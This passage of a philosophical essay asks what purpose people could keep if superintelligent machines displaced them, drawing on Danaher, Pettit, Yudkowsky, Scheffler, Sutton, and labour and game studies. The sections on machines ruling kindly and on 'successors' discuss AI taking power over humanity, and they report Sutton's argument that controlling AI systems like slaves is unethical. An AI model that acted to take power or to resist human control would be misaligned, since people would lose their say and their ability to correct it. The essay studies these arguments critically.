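John Martin Fischer disputed the second step in a 1994 reply. He argued that some pleasures, like a joke or a detective story, wear out, but others, like good meals, music and sex, seem to be repeatable with enough time between them. Bostrom makes a similar point about tea in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes. Someone's 162,330th cup, on her 200th birthday, may be as good as one she drank a century before. These pleasures would make a long life enjoyable but wouldn't give it much purpose, because people don't live in order to have them.

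The third step is also open to doubt. A six-year-old who wants to be a pirate has no interest in running a clinic at fifty, yet it isn't bad for her to grow up. If each stage of a life develops sensibly from the one before, it may not matter that the first and last have little in common. Bayesian Investor expects that someone who lived for millions of years would come to feel very differently about having a purpose. Williams could answer that a person today still has no particular reason to look forward to the contentment of a future self who would be like a stranger to them.

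A person who lived long enough might run out of memory. By Zheng and Meister's figures, a brain holds at most about 5 × 10¹⁴ bits and takes in about ten bits a second. Someone who remembered everything at that rate would be full after about 1.6 million years, and would then have to forget things or enlarge her brain. Forgetting would let her read old books as if for the first time, but it would also weaken her connection with the person who first read them.

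"The Makropulos Case" by Bernard Williams argues that living forever would become tedious, but few people need to decide about forever. With obedient machines, a person could live for another century and then consider whether she wanted one more. Elina Makropulos, the character Williams discusses, had the same choice and eventually refused the elixir that kept her alive.

### Harder problems for larger minds

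Enhancement might give people endless challenges or leave them with none. A small child enjoys noughts and crosses until she learns how to force a draw, and then she loses interest in it permanently. A sufficiently enhanced adult might lose interest in chess for the same reason, and then in most of what now takes a lifetime to learn.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the optimistic answer in a series of essays on what he called fun theory, published in December 2008 and January 2009 on the blog he then shared with Hanson. He argued that fun depends on learning something new, so repeating an activity with different details soon gets boring. Smarter people would get bored faster, but they could also take on problems they couldn't have understood before. He therefore wanted people to become more intelligent at a pace fast enough to outgrow their old challenges but slow enough to enjoy the new ones.

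Simple arithmetic supports him. There are 2ⁿ possible puzzles of n bits, so a mind that can handle puzzles ten bits longer has 1,024 times as many to choose from. The supply grows far faster than anyone could use it up. But most of those puzzles would be gibberish, and having more doesn't guarantee that more are interesting. Mathematics is a better reason for hope, since no finite list of methods settles every question in it.

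Minds that can rewrite themselves could also avoid boredom by changing what interests them. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), an uploaded man called Peer has changed his own mind so that carving table legs enthralls him, and he has made more than 160,000 of them. Bostrom uses Peer to distinguish feeling bored from having a boring life. Peer is never bored, but most of us would call his life boring and would not want to become him. Yudkowsky, who also discusses Peer, thinks boredom is worth keeping because it drives people towards something new.

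In the Bi interview, Bostrom suggests that people with very long lives should ration their discoveries, because ignorance might become scarce. Someone might save a good mystery for a special occasion, like a bottle of vintage champagne. The mystery would still be real to the person solving it, but if a machine had found the answer long before, she would be in William Seeker's position and her science would be a game.

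If enhanced people kept pace with the machines, however, they might find answers that nobody had. But among billions of equally brilliant people, one person would seldom be the only one who could solve a problem, and if she didn't solve it, someone else probably soon would. Yudkowsky makes a good case in his essays that such people need never run out of interesting things to do. He also used Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which humans live happily alongside far more capable machines, to discuss the separate question of whether anyone would need them to do those things.

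## Purpose if humans were displaced

People who command obedient machines can still decide what the machines should do, but displaced people may not be able to do even that. Machines might take the small-town doctor's job while she still had an income and a vote. They might also govern her country, kindly and permanently. Or she might belong to the last generation of humans, with machines carrying on afterwards.

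### Supported but not needed

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the legal philosopher John Danaher writes that human obsolescence is imminent. He explains in an interview with Futures Podcast, *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?*, that he expects that what people do will matter less, not that they will die out.

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, set out one thing people would lose. They consider four questions when judging how great an achievement is:

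- How valuable is the result? A neutral result, such as winning a Go tournament, can count, but a scientific breakthrough counts for more.
- How much did the person do to bring it about? A lottery winner buys the ticket, but luck does the rest.
- What did it cost her in effort, time, attention or stress? The cost can't be arbitrary, so nobody earns extra praise for writing a report with the wrong hand.
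- Did she do it voluntarily? A man who gives away his fortune deserves less credit if someone is holding a gun to his head.

Achievement can be judged by weighing several factors together. An amateur who finishes a marathon at gunpoint has still achieved something, and Mozart's operas would be just as impressive if he had found them easy to write.

If a machine takes over a doctor's whole job, her patients' recoveries are no longer her achievement. Danaher and Nyholm focus more on what happens if she works alongside the machine. She might maintain it, in which case her work would be necessary but secondary, like that of a touring musician's road crew. She might carry out its instructions, as an Amazon warehouse worker follows a route planned by an algorithm. Or she might supervise it. Supervising is the best of these jobs, but only a few people can have it, and even a supervisor may have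 little claim to the results. The programmers of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, did not work out its winning moves, some of which surprised them.

Automation tends to lower the value of what a worker produces, her part in producing it, and what she puts into it. It does less to make her work involuntary, and most workers have little choice about working anyway.

Danaher and Nyholm call the result an achievement gap, by analogy with a responsibility gap. If a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, perhaps nobody deserves the blame. Similarly, if a machine discovered why a disease runs in certain families, perhaps nobody would deserve the praise.

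The argument is convincing about particular jobs but less so about how much people achieve overall, because many jobs offer little achievement to lose. One of Danaher and Nyholm's own examples is a legal secretary who only staples papers. Suppose a clinic employs ten people, two of whom do work they could call an achievement. If machines take all ten jobs and three of the ten then write good books or build boats, the group achieves more than before, though perhaps the two who lost that work do not. Daniel Tigard, in *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, grants that automation threatens meaningful work but argues that the talk of achievement gaps rests on conceptual ambiguities.

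Danaher thinks work is bad for most people most of the time, so society should hasten its end. He worries more about automation in the rest of life, where it could block achievement, make the world harder to understand, capture people's attention, and manipulate or dominate them. People might end up as passive recipients of well-being who no longer change anything.

He considers two remedies. People could stay useful by merging with machines, but he doubts that this would be as practical or desirable as it first appears. He prefers a retreat into virtual worlds, where people would pursue goals with little consequence outside those worlds, much as in Suits's life of games.

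If Hurka is right about games, mastering a difficult one would still be an achievement even if humans were displaced. The designers would have made the game hard on purpose, but its difficulty isn't arbitrary if it gives the players something to be good at. Whoever devised the rules of Go also made the game hard on purpose, and Danaher and Nyholm still think that Lee Sedol's 18 world titles showed excellence worthy of praise.

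### Worth without usefulness

Many people would say the doctor's worth never depended on her achievements. Immanuel Kant argued in 1785 that whatever has a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while a person has dignity and so has no equivalent. On this view, a machine can replace the doctor's labour, which has a price, but not the doctor herself.

The Catholic Church holds a religious version of this view. In *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), two Vatican departments wrote that a person's worth rests on being created in the image of God, not on skills, achievements or success. The *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a formal letter of papal teaching, is about safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. Leo XIV signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, which condemned employers who treated workers as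 mere things for making money. Leo XIV had already told his cardinals that he chose his name partly because AI poses new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour.

The choice of date fits the importance that Catholic teaching gives to work. In *Laborem Exercens* (1981), John Paul II taught that work exists for people, not people for work, but also that people become more fully human by working. A Catholic can therefore believe that workers who are no longer needed keep their full worth but lose something important.

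People don't need religion to separate a person's worth from their usefulness. Almost everyone thinks killing a newborn is at least as wrong as killing a surgeon, although the newborn does no useful work.

But worth isn't the same as purpose, because the baby has full worth and no purposes. Knowing that she matters as much as ever may comfort the doctor who wakes up with nothing to do, but it doesn't tell her how to spend the morning. A believer has more of an answer, since no machine could love God and her neighbour for her. For everyone else, knowing that they still matter is useful mainly because it corrects a mistake. Someone who thinks losing her job has made her worthless may be unable to care about anything, and she might start choosing purposes again once she stopped believing that.

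Someone who is supported but not needed can therefore keep much of her purpose. She can choose projects and look after a sick friend, who may want her company more than the best medical advice. She can also work toward a common future, because a country whose machines do all the work still has to decide what kind of country to be. That last purpose depends on her keeping a say in the decision, which having dignity doesn't guarantee.

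### A kind master

Suppose next that the doctor's vote no longer changes anything, but the machines govern extremely well. The hospitals are excellent, nobody is poor, and no official interferes with her Italian lessons.

The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, best known from *Republicanism* (1997), implies that she is not free. Pettit thinks people are free only if nobody could interfere with them at will, so it isn't enough that nobody does. A slave whose master never gives him an order can do as he likes, but he is still not free, because the master may change his mind. Pettit also uses the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband indulges her in nearly everything, but her choices depend on his permission.

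Pettit distinguishes interference from domination. A speed limit interferes with drivers, but it doesn't dominate them if they share control of the government that sets it. A ruling superintelligence might interfere less than any government in history and still dominate everyone, because nobody could stop it from interfering.

This could damage purpose even if the machines were always kind. The doctor might spend twenty years planting a wood on the hill behind her house, knowing that the machines could take the hill at any time. She might also learn to want only what they are likely to allow, which would make her purpose only partly her own.

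Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two critics of Pettit, argue that freedom depends on how probable interference is. If the chance that the machines will take the hill is one in a million each year, the doctor's wood is safer than any landowner's has been under a human government. This is a good answer to the worry about long projects, if she can know the odds, but it doesn't give her back her say. The townspeople can ask the machines to keep the old railway, and the machines may consider the request with great care, but the townspeople can't decide the matter.

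Rules might help prevent domination. If a machine had to obey a constitution that people could amend, people would control the machine, and Pettit would have no objection. If neither people nor the machine could amend the constitution, the doctor would have virtually no influence over the railway, but it is less clear that anyone would be dominated, since no one could change the rules on a whim.

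### The extra lion

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to humans living alongside greater minds, whatever those minds might do to people. In *Amputation of Destiny*, one of his essays on fun theory, he discusses the Minds, the superintelligences that run the Culture in Iain M. Banks's novels. The Culture's human citizens neither have nor need money. They choose how they look and live in perfect health for about four hundred years. In a passage Yudkowsky quotes from *Consider Phlebas*, Banks writes that their society can't satisfy one desire from within, "the urge not to feel useless", so it sends agents to improve less advanced civilisations.

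Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor solution. The Minds could do the good works faster and better, so the humans' roles exist only to give them meaning. Rescuing people also can't give life a lasting purpose, because if the rescuers succeed, eventually no one will need rescuing. He argues that the Culture is worth having only if its citizens' lives are good in themselves.

Yudkowsky compares the Minds to Aslan, the talking lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children are supposed to be the heroes of *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, but Aslan musters the army and defeats the witch, so the children have little effect on the outcome. Yudkowsky then asks readers to imagine two versions of the Culture with the same wealth, health and freedom, one with Minds and one without. Anyone who prefers the second must think the Minds take something away, even if what they provide is worth more.

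He says superintelligent beings take the role of main character from humans. He proposes either keeping them off the human "playing field" while people gradually grow into Minds themselves, or creating new people with different emotions who don't feel overshadowed. He wants the first superintelligence to have no consciousness if possible, partly because creating a new kind of conscious mind is an enormous and irreversible step.

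But an unconscious machine could still cure every patient before the doctor arrived. Nobody would have replaced her as a main character, but she would have no more to do than before unless the machine held back. A commenter on the essay argues that if people can grow into Minds, someone will want to do it immediately, and whoever gets there first will overshadow everyone else. Another defends the Minds because human civilisations have so often fallen to people seeking glory in war. On that view, someone might want humans to have the leading role and still think it too dangerous.

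### People who never steered history

Most people have never been main characters in Yudkowsky's sense. A woman farming in 1300 had no influence over kings, wars or the price of grain, but her life still had a purpose. The computer scientist Richard Sutton similarly said in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that most of humanity has no influence over who controls the atom bombs or the nation states, but that people have much more control over their own lives and families.

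Religion supports the same reply more strongly. Billions of people have believed that a perfectly wise and powerful being governs the world, and many of them thought this gave their lives a purpose. Yudkowsky says that Christianity has the same problem as Narnia, but the example seems to count against him.

They also believed that God had left the ploughing to them. The farmer's children would have gone hungry without her, whoever was king. So the reply shows that people can have a purpose without steering history, but not that they can have one without being needed by anyone. It still works for a doctor whose patients depend on her while machines govern. If machines have also taken over her work, she has to rely on people who want her in particular.

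People can share in a decision without controlling it. In a country with ten million voters, each has only about a ten-millionth of the say, but together they decide the outcome, and many people have spent years working to change a single law. If a machine ruled, people would lose even this small share, because the voters together would no longer decide anything.

If machines ruled humans kindly, care for others would be the purpose most likely to survive, because people don't need permission to love one another. Projects people chose for themselves would survive only as far as the machines allowed. People could still serve a common future in small ways, by keeping up a language, a church or a woodland, but they couldn't decide together where their society was going.

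### If nobody came after us

If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to lack a purpose, but the people who see extinction coming might lose theirs long before they die.

In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) asks what we would do if we knew we would live a normal lifespan but an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after our death. (By "afterlife" he means other people's lives after our own.) Few of us would be indifferent just because we wouldn't be there to see it. This suggests we care about more than our own experiences.

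Some projects would clearly lose their point. A cure for cancer may be decades away, so a researcher looking for one would probably never find it. Even if she found it tomorrow, it would help people for only a short time.

In this story, the people we love would also die early, and that alone would horrify us. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *Children of Men*, in which no one has had a baby for more than 25 years. Nobody has to die early, yet most people sink into apathy. They lose interest even in sex, and the government opens pornography shops to encourage it. Books, music, food and wine seldom please the narrator any more.

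Scheffler doesn't insist on every detail, but his afterlife conjecture is that, in such a world, people would lose confidence in the value of many activities and stop seeing reasons to do them. Everyone now alive will be dead in the not too distant future, and world leaders don't treat this as a crisis, yet the end of births would be a catastrophe. He concludes that, in some ways, the arrival of strangers who do not yet exist matters more to us than our own survival.

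The conjecture is plausible for cancer research but less so for the enjoyment of dinner. *Death and the Afterlife*, a Boston Review essay on the lectures, includes the suggestion that this demoralisation might reach even simple pleasures enjoyed only for their own sake. It might, but feeling that something has lost its value doesn't show that it has. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, argues that value and meaning might survive in both of Scheffler's scenarios. A person who gave up cancer research could find other projects just as worthwhile and still be right to mourn the future she had expected.

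Besides, humanity will die out eventually. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, a boy stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Audiences laugh because billions of years seem long enough. But if a generation's activities had value only when another generation followed, the last generation's activities would have none, and it would be hard to see why making that generation possible was so valuable. So at least some things must be worth doing even if nobody comes afterwards.

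Caring for one another is the best candidate for a purpose that people could keep if they were displaced. A last generation of humans with superintelligent machines would avoid some of the horror of P. D. James's *The Children of Men*, where society decays as its people grow old, because the machines could grow the food and nurse the sick. A doctor could still sit with a dying friend, and it would matter to both of them. She could also finish any project short enough to complete in her lifetime. But she might wonder whether the machines that outlived her could give her longer projects a point.

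### The case for successors

Some people think that machines would make perfectly good heirs. Hans Moravec, who described a scenario in which robots price people out of existence, called such machines our "mind children" in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In *Robot* (1999), he urged people to give these machines every advantage and to bow out when humans had nothing more to contribute.

Sutton, who helped to create reinforcement learning, the method by which machines learn from rewards, gave Patel a four-part argument that succession is inevitable:

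1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so superintelligence will follow.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concludes that power will pass to AI or to people augmented by it.

The first premise is true, but it may not be enough to support the conclusion. Countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer without a world government, because they only had to agree about those chemicals. Superintelligence would be harder to give up, because whoever builds it stands to gain far more.

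The second and third premises are close to those of Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion, except that Sutton leaves out the defeaters. The fourth has some exceptions. The cleverest people in a country rarely govern it, and physicists built the atom bomb but didn't decide how to use it. But humans control what happens to chimpanzees, and the gap between a superintelligence and people might be more like the gap between people and chimpanzees.

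All four premises could be true without anyone dying. Humans might live on, rich and comfortable, in a world run by machines, and if the successors were augmented people, some of us might be among them. Moravec's conclusion also requires a reason why humans would disappear.

Sutton offers reasons to be proud instead. People have wanted to understand the mind for thousands of years, and building one would fulfil that ambition. He also places AI in a history of the universe in which dust became stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, but people are now starting to design intelligent things that can design others. He ranks this change among the universe's great stages. In *The future of AI*, a talk in Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) again presents AI as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development.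 If it is, he argues, we should embrace it with courage, pride and a sense of adventure.

But something inevitable can still be unwelcome. The sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and we don't have to take pride in that. A later stage of the universe isn't better merely because it is later. Sutton needs to show that the successors' existence would be good, which depends on what they are like.

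### What the heirs would be like

Patel accepted all four of Sutton's premises but asked about values. He said that counting machines as part of humanity wouldn't settle the matter, because the Nazis were human too, and we would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. Sutton had suggested that people could choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring. Perhaps they can, but that choice wouldn't protect them from any harm the AIs did.

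Sutton replied that humanity's record isn't very good, so he is open to change. He also warned against feeling entitled, as if being here first gave people a right to decide how the future goes. When Patel suggested giving AIs good values, Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone agrees on. Patel thought not, but he pointed out that parents who can't define true morality still teach their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Patel's argument seems better. Although disagreement about values is a good reason not to plan the next thousand years in detail, it doesn't justify being indifferent to whether our heirs are cruel.

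Some defenders of succession accept that not every successor would be good enough. The Trajectory's *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, a podcast episode with Sutton, is part of Daniel Faggella's "Worthy Successor" series, which asks how to define and create one.

Consciousness is probably the most important test. If the machines felt nothing, they might fill the galaxy with mathematics and engineering that nobody could enjoy. Bostrom has compared such a world to a Disneyland without children. Nobody knows how to rule this out, and if people handed over the world to machines they wrongly believed were conscious, nobody would be left to notice the mistake. Machines that learn from human writing can talk fluently about feelings whether or not they have any, so their testimony is weak evidence.

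Conscious machines would raise a different problem, because it might be wrong to control them. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argues that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical. He has a point if they are conscious and want to be free. But since declining to create a mind doesn't wrong it, this is also a reason not to build such systems yet, or to build machines without feelings first, as Yudkowsky proposed.

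### Who agreed to it

Sutton told Patel it was very important that change be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his first premise, because if no organisation speaks for humanity, none can consent on its behalf. A few laboratories would decide for more than eight billion people, most of whom had not been asked. In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky says he would not create a conscious superintelligence on his own authority, because doing so might already mean that humanity had passed on the torch.

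An advocate could reply that nobody consents to the next generation of humans either. But few children grow up to govern a country, and people can vote against those who do. The comparison would be closer if the machines arrived slowly, lived under the same laws as everyone else, and gained power only as people chose to give it to them. People could then refuse the succession, but Sutton's argument that it is inevitable gives no assurance that they could.

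Suppose, though, that the last people did agree, and that the successors were conscious and decent. Some of the projects that Scheffler thinks would lose their point might then keep it:

| Project | What it needs from the future | Could successors provide it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cure for cancer | Patients | No, unless they have bodies like ours |
| A novel or a symphony | An audience | Yes, if they enjoy such things |
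| A religion or a craft | Someone to carry it on | Perhaps, if they practise it and don't merely store a record |
| The life of a nation | Members | Only if they belong to it |

The doctor's medical research would end with her last patient, but she might write down what the town was like, hoping someone would want to know. She would be writing for her friends, unless the machines were conscious and curious, in which case she would be serving a future she had some share in.

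## Evidence from people who lost their work or were outperformed by machines

Nobody has lived with a superintelligence, but millions of people have lost their jobs, and chess players have spent almost thirty years alongside machines that can beat their champion. Mathematicians began to have a similar experience in 2026. None of these people is in quite the same position as the small-town doctor, but we can use their experiences to check arguments about her that otherwise rest on imagination.

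### A village without work

The textile factory at Marienthal, a village near Vienna, shut down in 1929 and 1930. When a team of young researchers arrived in late 1931, about three quarters of the 478 families had nobody in work. The team collected time diaries, records of meals and children's essays, and counted whatever they could. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published the findings in 1933 as *Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal*.

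The villagers had plenty of free time, but they did less with it than before. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging. A hidden observer watching people walk down the main street saw about two thirds of the men stop at least twice, but only about a sixth of the women. The women still had households to run, on much less money, so their days kept their structure. Many of the men could hardly say what they had done between getting up and lunch.

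In *Employment and Unemployment* (1982), Jahoda argued that a job supplies five things besides pay, whether or not the employer intends it: a timetable, contact with people outside the family, a share in goals larger than one's own, status, and regular activity. The shared goals are closest to the sense of purpose at issue here. If she was right, paying people replaced by machines would make up for only part of their loss.

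Marienthal can't prove this, because the villagers were also desperately poor. Families the researchers called unbroken had about 34 schillings a month per adult, while apathetic ones had about 19, so hunger could explain much of the apathy. The psychologist David Fryer later criticized Jahoda's theory on these grounds. He argued that poverty and insecurity stop people from planning, and that without them people would find much of what they need for themselves.

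Membership of political organisations in the village also fell. This weakens the hope that people without jobs would devote themselves to deciding what the machines should do, though well-fed citizens might behave differently.

### Separating the money from the job

Later studies leave little doubt that unemployment harms mental health. *Unemployment Impairs Mental Health* (Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser, 2009) combined 237 studies that compared people with and without jobs and 87 that followed people over time. About 34 percent of the unemployed had psychological problems, compared with 16 percent of those in work. The studies that followed people found that their mental health got worse after they lost a job and improved when they found another. People with psychological problems may also be more likely to lose their jobs, which would explain some of the gap. The gap was larger in countries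 with weak unemployment benefits or very unequal incomes, so money accounts for part of it.

The best test of how much a job itself adds to well-being, apart from the pay, took place in the Rohingya refugee camps of Bangladesh, where few people can work. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Reshmaan Hussam, Erin Kelley and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 745 refugees to paid work, the same value in weekly cash without work, or a control group. Work improved well-being substantially more than the money alone did. Two thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay, although they were very poor.

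This is strong evidence that work can supply something money doesn't, but it doesn't show what. The refugees may have liked being useful, or they may just have liked the routine and the company. If it was the routine and company, a choir or a football club might do as well, and machines wouldn't threaten either. The refugees also had few other ways to fill a day. The doctor could study Italian, visit her granddaughter or join the choir, so a cheque might do more for her than it did for them.

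A trial in Marienthal itself supports the same conclusion. From 2020 the Austrian authorities offered a job to every long-term unemployed resident of the municipality that includes the old factory village. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner, in *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal*, found that the jobs improved people's sense of collective purpose, their social contacts and the structure of their days. The trial had only 62 participants. The jobs also raised their incomes, so unlike the refugee study, the trial can't separate the effects of pay from those of purpose.

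Most people who are given money and remain free to work keep working. Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, studied 1,000 Americans on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years. The recipients worked one to two hours a week less than people who received $50 a month, and spent most of the extra time on leisure. In a 2004 study of 117 lottery winners in Ohio, Richard Arvey and colleagues found that about 85 percent had kept working. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players between five and 22 years after the draw. Large prizes had lastingly increased winners' satisfaction with their lives, but had much smaller effects on their day-to-day happiness and mental health.

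So a windfall doesn't generally ruin people. But these studies are weak evidence about a world without jobs, because the winners could choose whether to work, a choice that full automation would take away.

A few hours of paid work a week may be enough to provide the mental health benefits of a job. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues (2019) followed about 71,000 British adults and found that when people without jobs took up to eight hours of paid work a week, their risk of mental health problems fell by about 30 percent. Longer hours brought no clear further benefit. If that holds generally, a society in which machines did most of the work could share out the rest and keep much of the benefit of jobs, provided there was still some work worth sharing.

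### Retirement and the shame of being idle

Retired people have lost their work without losing their standing, so they are a better comparison for a comfortable world without jobs. Ayse Yemiscigil, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Ashley Whillans (2021) studied 8,113 Americans in *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life*. People who already feel aimless or ill may retire sooner, so to isolate the effect of retirement, the researchers used the ages at which Americans become eligible for a state pension, which prompt people to retire whatever their state of mind. Retirement raised people's sense of purpose, and most of the gain was among poorer people who had disliked their jobs.

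This fits Danaher's view that most work is bad for most people, and it counts against the idea that people need a job to have a purpose. It is less reassuring for the doctor, who loves her work. Martin Pinquart did find, in a 2002 review of 70 studies, that purpose tends to be lower in old age, but illness and the deaths of friends could explain that even if retirement has no effect.

Part of the pain of unemployment seems to come from failing to do what everyone else does. In *Changing Identity*, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that Germans who went straight from unemployment to retirement became more satisfied with their lives once they could call themselves retired, though their days presumably changed very little. Andrew Clark (2003) found that unemployment hurt British people less when more of those around them were also out of work.

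Studies of the unemployed probably exaggerate how bad a world without jobs would be, even apart from the effects of poverty, because nobody would be ashamed of having no job if nobody had one. Studies of the retired may make such a world look too good. A retired nurse can remember the patients she helped and feel that she has earned her rest. A twenty-year-old whom nobody has ever needed has no such memories, and no group studied so far is much like her.

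### Chess and Go

The computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and chess has thrived since. According to an essay in Nautilus, more people play now than ever, and the website Chess.com has passed 150 million members. Membership is a poor measure of how many people play, because anyone can open an account and then forget about it. The game also gained from the internet, the pandemic and the hit television series *The Queen's Gambit*. Still, people clearly didn't give up chess once machines could beat them.

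Nautilus offers mechanical watches as another encouraging example. Quartz watches, which appeared in 1969, kept far better time and nearly destroyed the Swiss industry. It recovered by selling craftsmanship. But a craft can survive competition from a machine even when most of its workers lose their jobs. Employment in Swiss watchmaking fell from about 90,000 in 1970 to little more than 30,000 in the mid-1980s.

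Lee Sedol, one of the world's top Go players, lost to the program AlphaGo four games to one in 2016 and retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told the news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He later said that he had learned Go as a kind of art and could no longer enjoy it. He had also quarrelled with the Korean professionals' association, so the machine may not have been his only reason for retiring. Other professionals kept playing. Whether a player can bear being second to a machine seems to depend on why he plays, and Lee had played to be the best.

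The Go professionals who kept playing got better. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a modern Go program to estimate how much each of 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 helped or hurt the player's chance of winning. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo appeared. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and those moves were better than earlier novelties.

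Some of the improvement must be imitation, since players who copied one program would score well when another program rated their moves. Imitation was part of what Lee disliked. Even so, the finding counters the fear that people stop trying to improve when they can't be the best.

Chess and Go suggest that people can still find purpose in games after machines outperform them, but they are much less reassuring about work such as medicine. A chess player still competes against people of roughly her own strength, whom she can beat, and spectators pay to watch two people struggle. Tournaments also ban computers, which harms nobody because nothing outside the game depends on finding the best move. If a hospital banned the best diagnostic machine so that its doctors could keep feeling useful, patients would die. Nearly all of today's players also do something else, so their experience doesn't show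 whether games alone could give a life purpose.

### Working with a machine

Most people who use AI today work with it rather than being replaced or beaten by it. Experiments have begun to measure how working with it feels.

In *Human-Generative AI Collaboration Enhances Task Performance but Undermines Human's Intrinsic Motivation* (2025), Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues describe four online experiments in which more than 3,500 people did everyday office tasks, such as writing an email or thinking up ideas. People did the first task better with AI, but the improvement disappeared when they then did a different task alone. They also felt more in control than before, but less motivated and more bored. They lost interest when the help stopped, so working alone may have seemed dull by comparison. People who always had AI help might not lose interest in the same way.

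In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a preprint by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. After the first session, 16 of the 18 who had written without help said the essay was entirely their own, compared with nine of the 18 who had used ChatGPT. The study was small, and the participants had little reason to care about the essays.

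People may enjoy AI more when the work is their own job. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop ideas for new products. Those who used AI reported more excitement and less anxiety than those who did not. But the exercise lasted only about a day, so some of the excitement may have come from novelty.

One much-quoted finding deserves no weight. A 2024 preprint claimed that 82 percent of scientists at a large company became less satisfied with their work after the company introduced AI, but in May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where the author had been a student, announced that it had no confidence in the data.

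These experiments measured moods over minutes or days. They suggest that people feel less attached to work that a machine has done for them, as Danaher and Nyholm's achievement gap would predict, but brief boredom is very different from a life without purpose. Mathematicians are the closest example of people who face losing what they built their lives around.

### What happened to mathematics in 2026

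Mathematics lies somewhere between Go and medicine. People enjoy it and compete at it, but they also do it to find things out, and universities pay mathematicians because other people use the results.

In July 2026 the Canadian mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, then announced that he was leaving to work on AI safety at OpenAI. *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, published by Understanding AI, quotes his prediction that AI would very shortly be "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". According to Klainerman, Tsimerman said in his lecture that this would happen within a few years and would include inventing conjectures and definitions as well as proving theorems. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal on the same day, disagreed. He expected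 people to go on creating theories while machines filled in the details, and thought the joy of studying mathematics would not change.

Tsimerman's new employer profits when people believe such forecasts, but he had acted on his own forecast before he joined. Globes' *כוכב המתמטיקה שחושש מבינה מלאכותית אך הצטרף ל־OpenAI* (2026) reports that he was unsure what future mathematics had, so he had stopped supervising graduate students who were not working on AI. Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026) adds that much of his identity still comes from being a mathematician, and that he feels a kind of grief as old problems are solved.

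More of these problems were soon solved. On 8 September, OpenAI claimed that its AI had solved one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof is meant to show that a smooth fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can reach a point where the equations break down, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages.

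A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts about 372 problems. A day later it withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI therefore published results on fewer than one in ten of them.

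By late November, about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof, and OpenAI had corrected several more manuscripts whose errors had invalidated their conclusions (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). In *After the heroes* (2026), McBurnett describes running all the Lean proofs himself and finding them internally consistent, though that doesn't establish that each one proves what its manuscript claims. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but also expects some possibly serious errors among those that no computer has checked.

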